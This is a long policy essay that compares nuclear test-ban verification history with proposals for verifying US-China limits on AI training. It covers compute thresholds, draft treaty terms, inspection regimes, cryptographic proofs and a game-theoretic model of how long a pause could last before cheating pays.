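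US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on 11 November that the US-China dialogue on AI had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. As of early December, the talks do not appear to have produced any agreement on verification.

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The independent checks could become a form of verification, but other governments have not yet negotiated them.

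Some of the demand for verification comes from the companies that a treaty would restrict. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The request went only to the US government, and Chinese officials would distrust a tool that only the United States had tested, just as Soviet negotiators in Geneva distrusted American seismic data in 1959.

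### Experts and trials before a treaty

The Group of Scientific Experts had worked on seismic monitoring for almost eighteen years when negotiations on the comprehensive treaty began. No government appears to have set up a comparable group for AI, though at least two proposals would be steps toward one.

*Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay by Panda and James McKeon (2026), proposes an "expert verification exchange". Both men come from nuclear weapons policy, and they think that AI verification researchers and nuclear specialists should talk to each other more. They argue that the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political, although the available instruments also set limits. Good technical work on AI could therefore fail if nobody can turn it into a diplomatic agreement and a lasting institution. They want technical advisers to assemble and start work now, even if a political opportunity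 seems unlikely. The test-ban record supports starting early, since the negotiators of 1994 inherited a network design that seismologists had already tried out.

Daley proposes that experts jointly test candidate verification systems in short cycles, before governments harden their treaty positions. Government agencies, AI developers, chip makers, cloud companies, hardware security specialists and independent scientists would take part. They would measure what each system can detect, what secrets it reveals and how quickly it gives warning. The first rounds could be unofficial, or each country could run its own exercise in parallel.

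Before a test, the participants would agree on what kind of cheater to assume. They would disclose their funding, have independent teams repeat the work and report the margin of error. A panel that both sides trust would handle the most sensitive tests, publishing its conclusions but keeping its methods secret. These rules address a failure in 1959, when the Soviet delegation proposed leaving out certain seismic stations after everyone had seen their readings. Daley admits that the panel would be of little use if the parties did not trust its members.

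Daley considers the Group of Scientific Experts an imperfect model because it took two decades, which is a serious objection given how fast AI changes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls to a third every year. Thirteen years passed between the seismologists' first recommendation of a trial and their first full-scale exchange of waveforms. If the AI trend lasted that long, the number of operations would fall by a factor of 3^13, or about 1.6 million. A method designed to find large clusters of chips would be useless well before then.

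The United States and China do not appear to have held any joint trial of AI monitoring.

### Who would receive the data

All members of the 1996 test-ban treaty can get data from its monitoring stations through one centre in Vienna. The nearest equivalent in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's June 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, is a system of advance notice. A developer would notify its own government, or an international body chosen by governments, before training a highly capable model. The company renting out the chips would check for the notice before granting access. At first, this would apply only to large training runs.

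The brief calls this approach technically feasible and compares it with existing rules that require airlines to check passenger lists and banks to check customers' identities. But it warns that a developer could rent chips in a country that does not take part. A government that trains models in its own data centres also has no outside supplier to check on it, so the scheme would be better at supervising companies than at reassuring rival states. The scientists wrote the brief as independent advisers, and it does not state a UN position.

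They also considered building the checks into the chips, which would remove the need for an auditor that every party trusts. Experts disagreed widely about whether this could work between states. The most optimistic estimated that it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, and the most pessimistic thought it was impossible.

The brief also suggests "neutral data centers", which the parties would build and guard together so that they could run sensitive computations in a building that neither side controls alone. These would be much like the shared sites that other researchers want for repeating declared work. Unlike the centre in Vienna, they would not collect monitoring reports from around the world.

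Daley's proposal for a jointly run technical secretariat comes closer. National laws would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. The secretariat would receive a narrow selection of these records, compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring, and request access to a site if it found a discrepancy. The two governments would decide in advance what counts as a serious breach and what its consequences would be. The secretariat's job would therefore be strictly technical, like that of the Vienna centre. However, it could request site visits itself, which only member states can do under the 1996 treaty.

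### A draft treaty on superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues at MIRI have written the most detailed proposal, a draft treaty with commentary on most of its articles. It is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The White House's term "super intelligence" is much broader. They concede that the political will for the treaty does not exist and suggest starting with transparency measures.

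| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approved techniques only, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| More than 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Forbidden |

A technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above 10^24 FLOP.

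The draft would also require any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them and register them. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s running at maximum speed could reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about a week, but would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the threshold for forbidden runs.

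The 150-kiloton limit of 1974 left most weapons work undisturbed. Scher and colleagues propose a limit on AI training, 10^24 FLOP, that developers have already passed. By their count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that level by mid-2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which governments scrapped dozens of warships, as a precedent for setting a limit below what the parties already have.

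The draft includes this margin because nobody knows how large a training run has to be before it becomes dangerous, and because the same number of FLOP produces a more capable model each year. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP can match one that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP two years earlier. For this reason the draft also forbids research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Inspectors would have to interview researchers and keep track of where they work. The 1996 test-ban treaty has no counterpart to this, since it doesn't restrict what weapon designers may think about.

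An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its only members at first. It would act by consensus and appoint the Director-General of the technical body. Each Council member could also veto the technical body's decisions.

The Director-General could change the FLOP thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless both Council members approved it. The 1974 treaty needed no such procedure, because its 150-kiloton limit is the same amount of energy in any year. An AI agreement without one could become obsolete while diplomats were still discussing an amendment.

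The technical body would have far more power than the data centre in Vienna, which leaves every judgment about an event to the member states. It could refuse to let a training run start, pause one that showed worrying abilities, and draw the line between permitted and forbidden research. The Council would decide whether a country had violated the treaty. The technical body would pass everything it learned to the United States and China, which would each make their own assessment. Other members would have no right to this data, whereas the 1996 treaty gives all its members access to the data collected under it.

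Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, poses a difficulty that the test ban never had to the same degree. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the three-way agreement with the United States under which Taiwan lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear facilities, even though Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

### Who could order an inspection

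The MIRI draft would let any member request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, but inspectors could go only if the whole Council agreed. The inspected country would then have 24 hours to open the site. Both it and the requesting country would have to approve the inspection team, and no country would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

Because the Council acts by consensus, either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The Soviet Union demanded the same power in 1958, but the 1996 treaty gives it to no state. The veto would do limited harm at declared data centres, where inspectors would have continuing access. It would matter most at hidden sites, and finding those is the main reason to have challenge inspections. Scher and colleagues call these inspections critical, but probably neither government would sign without the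 veto. They rely partly on each side's intelligence services to compensate for the veto. The draft would also let members sabotage or destroy another country's AI hardware as a last resort, which would be more dangerous than an inspection.

A proposal from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University would reduce the role of governments. In the June 2026 post *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari suggest a new organisation with a monitoring network. The network would draw on data from power grids, chip exports, patterns of cloud use, and measurements that companies volunteer. Inspectors would routinely visit the largest facilities, and would visit others when a member asked. Unusual monitoring data would also trigger an inspection automatically, without anyone having to make an accusation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that governments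 have historically not requested challenge inspections when the suspected violator had a powerful protector.

In 1958, Robert Bacher made much the same suggestion for unexplained seismic signals. The difficulty then was the number of earthquakes, and for AI it would be the number of harmless anomalies. The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. If an AI organisation watched 1,300 data centres and each produced one unexplained anomaly a month, automatic triggers would require 15,600 inspections a year. The inspectors could ask the owner for an explanation first and visit only if it failed to convince them, but that would again depend on somebody's judgment. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave calibrating the triggers to later work.

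They also point out that inspectors at the nuclear and chemical agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Seismologists had few offers of much higher pay to draw them away from verification work.

### Nuclear, chemical or test-ban inspectors

Many proposals for AI take the International Atomic Energy Agency as their model. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) goes through the agency's methods one by one. The agency's situation resembles that of an AI inspector in one respect, because it checks that civilian facilities do only civilian work. A test-ban network instead monitors for nuclear explosions, none of which are permitted.

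Panda and McKeon complain that writers on AI conflate safeguards with arms control verification. The agency's safeguards are meant to detect whether a country is diverting nuclear material from its civilian programme to weapons. Arms control verification lets the parties to an agreement check whether the others are keeping to the limits they negotiated. It can be almost entirely remote, like the test-ban network, or very intrusive. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. A cap on AI training that the United States and China negotiated as rivals would be arms control, even if some of the inspectors' daily work looked like safeguards.

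Andersson Sundén and colleagues drew on a database of 99 verification mechanisms from 33 treaties. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95 percent of cases. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an international organisation in 47 percent of cases. These organisations also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty with many members needs its own inspectorate, because a neutral secretariat is easier to coordinate and its findings are harder to dismiss as political. The figures are useful to a negotiator because they show what governments have been willing to sign, but they don't measure which system catches more cheating.

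They prefer the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague as the model for the institution, mainly because of how it involves industry. Companies own most large AI data centres and most chemical plants, while governments own nuclear test sites. They would take the continuous monitoring network from the test ban, and they do not want to give the International Atomic Energy Agency the extra work. They also see limits to the chemical model. Sarin, a nerve agent, has no civilian use, but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. The chemical inspectors' procedures from 1997 still largely work, while AI abilities change over 6 to 24 months.

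Their claim that a promise not to interfere with national technical means would be new in a multilateral treaty is doubtful. They found such promises only in treaties between two states, but Scher and colleagues cite similar language in the 1996 test-ban treaty, which 188 states have signed. An AI treaty could therefore borrow that language.

### A role for states without leading AI companies

The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (28 September 2026) argued that Australia could be a credible member of a multilateral body because it has no leading AI developer to protect and would gain little from stealing a rival's methods. The article accepted that Beijing would hardly regard Australia as neutral, given its alliance with the United States.

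According to the article, Australia helped save the test-ban treaty in 1996. Australia hosts 21 of the treaty's monitoring facilities, the third most of any country. The Australian safeguards office, which oversees the country's nuclear and test-ban obligations, already develops new verification methods with universities and research agencies. Australia's AI Safety Institute, announced in December 2025 with A$29.9 million over four years, has an agreement with Anthropic to carry out joint safety evaluations. But the safeguards office does not deal with AI, and the institute has no explicit mandate for verification.

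The Lowy Institute article therefore proposes that the Australian government fund a research programme, planned jointly by the two bodies and open to universities, start-ups and data-centre operators. Australia has 160 data centres and another 90 in development. The government could support volunteers who let researchers install monitoring equipment, for example to test whether electricity use reveals AI training. These tests would provide evidence from whole data centres, which is still missing.

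Sweden's role in the test-ban talks is probably a better precedent than Australia's in 1996, when Australia rescued a text that others had already negotiated. Sweden had no nuclear weapons, but its scientists kept the Group of Scientific Experts going for twenty years before there was a treaty.

States outside the leading group might end up with duties and little influence. *Who watches the watchers*, an essay that draws on 128 arms-control agreements, finds that monitoring power and the burden of compliance tend to grow together, while the power to contest decisions lags behind. It warns that an "IAEA for AI" could repeat the inequality of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons while the other members go without them, and that poorer countries would not accept this indefinitely. Under the MIRI draft, for example, Australia would have to register its clusters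 and open them to American and Chinese inspectors. It would have no vote on the Council and could join its discussions only if the United States and China both agreed to invite it.

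## How far the comparison with nuclear testing holds

Members of an AI treaty would have to decide how much inspectors may see, even if every member had a vote. Seismologists in Norway could record a Soviet nuclear test without learning much about the bomb. But an AI data centre may use the same chips to train a commercial model, analyse intelligence and run military software, so an inspector checking one kind of work may learn about the others.

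### The price of access

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think this problem explains why arms control is so rare. As Daley summarises their argument, a government needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but that access may also reveal weaknesses it could exploit in a later war. The two sides can agree only if the inspected government can safely allow enough access to satisfy the inspecting government. Agreement is hardest when nobody can monitor compliance from outside and when forbidden and permitted work go on in the same building.

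The 1963 treaty fits this account, since it left out the underground tests for which Washington wanted inspectors on Soviet territory. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compared missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else, while a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. Daley places AI data centres between the two. Outsiders can find a large one, but inspectors trying to establish the size of a training run may ask how many chips it used, how they were connected and how busy they were. They could also use the answers to work out how fast the country can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

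This trade-off is one of three warnings that Daley takes from arms control. The others are that better analysis of monitoring data also improves spying, and that governments make a political decision about how much doubt to accept, as Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification describes. He mainly argues that solving one of these problems can worsen another. A country that fears spying restricts the data it hands over, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which require more access and so increase the fear of spying. Better software may not help, because a program that finds forbidden training in power records might also reveal a laboratory's schedule. The inspected country also has to allow for what future software could find in stored data.

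Daley's loop is a real danger. Something like it happened in 1959, when the Hardtack data raised American doubts and Soviet negotiators saw them as a pretext for more inspections. But the loop is not inevitable, because better monitoring sometimes made agreement easier. It helped lower the American request for inspections between 1961 and 1963, and the joint measurements of 1988 removed the main technical objection to a treaty.

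### Checks that release only the answer

Daley's remedy is a requirement he calls filterability. A check should reveal whether a party has complied and as little else as possible, and the inspected party should be able to confirm what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on.

Arms control offers a partial precedent. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors enforced the 1987 ban on the Soviet SS-20 missile, which looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25. The inspectors told the two missiles apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads.

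The closest digital equivalent is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a checker confirm that a statement is true without seeing the data behind it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains the procedure for AI models. The owner first makes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the weights or other data that prevents anyone from changing them later. Software then rewrites the computation as a long list of equations and proves that the owner knows values that satisfy all of them.

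Such proofs are still far too slow for large training runs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* lists a system called VeriDP for auditing training. It handles models with up to 11.2 million weights and needs 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per training example on one processor core. At that rate, a million examples would take between four and 98 days on one core, and a model with 100 billion weights is about 9,000 times larger than the largest VeriDP handles. VeriDP also proves only that the developer followed a declared privacy procedure at each step, not that the run stayed below a FLOP threshold.

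Researchers have made more progress with checks on finished models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that full proofs take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of weights. The paper's method checks only samples of the computation, so it takes milliseconds but provides less certainty than a full proof. It is designed to show that a cloud service used the promised model, not how that model was trained.

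Even a fast and perfect proof would cover only the work that an owner submitted. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which proposes a way to record what a data centre's chips send and receive, leaves undeclared computing out of its scope. A series of proofs can also reveal more than any single proof. If a laboratory sent one for each training run, its rival would learn how many runs it made and when. Sending reports on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything had run, would hide the timing, but Daley accepts that some leakage is unavoidable. He cites research that reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but describes the idea that the approach would work against a hostile state as conjecture.

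Filterability is a sensible goal for engineers, but governments could not rely on it for an agreement signed soon. They would need cruder protections, such as guarded buildings and deliberately coarse sensors. The experiments with electrical current give some hope that coarse sensors would work, because the software remained almost as accurate with far fewer readings.

### A threshold that needs constant revision

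A limit in kilotons never needs adjusting, but an agreement meant to keep a given AI ability out of reach would have to keep lowering its FLOP threshold as algorithms improve. If the computation needed falls by two-thirds every year, the rate that MIRI's draft treaty cites, a threshold revised annually would be up to three times too high just before each revision.

Lowering the threshold makes verification more expensive. By Shavit's formula, cutting the threshold to a third triples the number of inspections needed. If the world's computing capacity also quadrupled in the same year, twelve times as many inspections would be needed. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP that required about 760 inspectors would then, after the same changes, require more than 9,000.

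Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could urgently revise the limit alone, but the United States and China would have to approve the change within 30 days. That deadline is short enough, since the computation needed to reach a given capability would fall by only about 9 percent in a month. Approval is harder to count on, because a lower limit would hurt one country more than the other.

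A single FLOP threshold would favour the country with better algorithms, much as the magnitude limit proposed in 1960 would have allowed larger explosions in Nevada than in Kazakhstan. Seismologists could eventually measure the difference between the test sites, but companies keep their best algorithms secret. The parties might therefore have to reveal valuable research to agree on a fair revision of the threshold.

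Even frequent revisions to the training threshold would not limit computing done after training. A developer can often get better answers from a finished model by letting it work longer on each question, and Daley points out that this can add new abilities without another training run. To limit this computing, governments would have to regulate how companies run their models, which many data centres do every day.

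Daley still defends monitoring training compute in the near term, because a large run needs visible equipment and produces evidence before anyone can use the model. He treats the threshold as a warning sign, not a measure of what a model can do. This argument works well for an agreement that requires countries to declare large runs, although a country that expected a small lead to become a lasting monopoly would have little reason to sign. It is weaker for an agreement meant to prevent a particular AI capability for many years.

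### Less time to respond each month

Governments also need time to act on what monitoring reveals. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to stop developing more capable AI for 36 months while continuing safety research. One country is six months behind the other. Both keep adding chips during the pause, and computing power doubles every six months.

If the lagging country secretly resumes research on the first day of a pause, it needs 12 months to reach the level where the leader stopped. This is longer than its six-month lag because 81 percent of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has less to copy as it catches up. If it starts a year into the pause, it has more chips and needs only 8.6 months, and after two years it needs 5.7. The leader has to discover the cheating and restart its own research within that time, which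 shrinks as the pause goes on even though the visible gap between the countries stays the same.

Gan then asks how much monitoring would make cheating unprofitable. Each country gets 2.5 points if both observe the pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1.0 if the other discovers the cheating in time and an open race follows. Let p be the chance of discovery in time. Cheating does not pay if

1.0p + 3.2(1 − p) ≤ 2.5

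which means that p must be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent. If inspectors would discover cheating at an average rate of m times a month, their chance of doing so within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). This reaches 32 percent when

m = 0.383 / w

so a shorter response time requires more monitoring. Monitoring costs each country 27m points, and each gains 1.5 points by avoiding the race. Neither will therefore pay for a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. At that rate, the response time must be at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months when the pause has lasted 18.9 months. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth to either country.

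The date changes considerably with the inputs.

| Change to the example | Last month in which both countries would cooperate |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Both countries must do the same safety research | 25.5 |
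| The country behind has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Gan presents 18.9 months as an illustration, not a forecast. The points follow from the values that countries are assumed to place on survival and control, and no evidence guided those values. The example assumes that every discovery is correct and that the leader can restart immediately. It also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, although in the same model the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final level of AI first. When Gan used the much higher risks of catastrophe from the scenario behind the model, cooperation was possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, an open race would be so dangerous that the leader would not carry out its threat to restart.

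Two of these simplifications probably make the agreement look easier to keep. The monitoring cost covers resources but not the secrets that monitoring reveals, so the calculation leaves out the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. Also, if a 32 percent chance of timely discovery is enough to deter cheating, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Even with the most monitoring that the countries would pay for, the chance of timely discovery on the first day is only about 49 percent, which is too low for a government that wants reliable warning.

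The seismic experts had twenty years, more than twelve times as long as Gan's 18.9 months. But they were preparing for a treaty, while Gan's period starts only when a pause begins. Experts on AI monitoring could begin now without using up any of that time, and if they halved the cost of monitoring, the period in Gan's example would extend to 31.8 months. Once the pause had started, they would still have much less time for repairs than the seismologists, who took several years to replace much of their network's design after the 1991 trial exposed serious faults.

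The response time shrinks in the model because computing power keeps growing during the pause. It would shrink more slowly if the agreement also limited the installation of new chips, but both countries would then have to give up commercial growth as well as research.

### Privately owned chips and expertise

A government could largely comply with a nuclear test ban by giving orders to its own weapons laboratories. The scientists who advised on the ban mostly worked for states, universities or laboratories with government contracts. In AI, private companies hold most of the chips and training data, and employ most of the people who understand them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a discussion among more than 60 specialists. It compares the less than $50 billion spent on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that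 built the first atomic bombs, with more than $400 billion of investment in AI data centres.

Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, write that the leading AI laboratories can alter global security faster than governments can design rules. Ankit Panda and Christopher LaRoche argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2026 that nuclear weapons offer "no comparable analog to the public release" of such a widely usable technology. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, quotes them and adds that the head of a single company can decide to release it. Daley warns that monitoring may detect a forbidden run only after someone has copied the model. The other government would then learn of the run too late for the warning to be useful.

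The usual reply to concerns about private ownership is that governments can pass laws requiring companies to cooperate. Daley's proposed agreement would require companies to keep records and open their data centres, and the Chemical Weapons Convention already relies on inspections of private plants. Private ownership can also help researchers. In 1986 an American environmental group put seismologists in Kazakhstan within weeks of signing an agreement, when the US government was unwilling to do so. An AI company could similarly let outsiders attach meters to its chips without waiting for a treaty.

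The reply is convincing about access but less convincing about expertise. At the 1959 talks, each scientist's position on the seismic data matched his nationality. Engineers on an AI panel might have an employer's interests to protect as well as a country's. Yet the panel would hardly be able to work without them, because they know best what normal work in a large data centre looks like.

### What the critics would keep

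Many critics of the nuclear analogy are objecting to broader comparisons than the test ban. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested an agency modelled on the American regulator of nuclear power plants. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and collects the common objections: AI has uses throughout the economy, it is digital and hard to detect, private organisations develop it, experts disagree about its risks, and it changes quickly and unpredictably.

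NIPP, an American defence policy institute, calls it a "category error" to apply arms control's methods of counting and capping weapons to a general-purpose technology. It thinks the real contest is over inputs such as computing power, chip factories, talent and energy. This is a strong objection to treating AI models like warheads, but inspectors can count some of these inputs. The technology's general-purpose nature is a harder problem, because countries want more chips for ordinary economic reasons, whereas few people outside the weapons programmes needed nuclear tests.

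Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that independent experts can check, and that nothing comparable can detect in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. This is a serious obstacle to an agreement about what models may do, but less of an obstacle to a limit on training, because a chip's location and electricity use can also be measured physically.

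Hatz thinks the analogy is useful even where AI and nuclear weapons differ. Researchers can use it to describe rivalry between states, learn from policies that failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. In her view, even a nuclear policy that could not work for AI can be instructive if researchers understand why. The specialists convened by the Federation of American Scientists called the analogy "informative and incomplete". They doubted that the International Atomic Energy Agency was a suitable model, and the policy options drawn from their discussion favour smaller confidence-building steps.

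Panda has criticised the analogy as much as anyone, but he and James McKeon say it still offers useful guidance in some areas, including verification. In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), LaRoche and Panda argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. The test-ban record partly supports them, since disagreements in Washington helped delay the 1974 treaty's entry into force for sixteen years. But governments' experts can start testing instruments together before domestic laws are finished.
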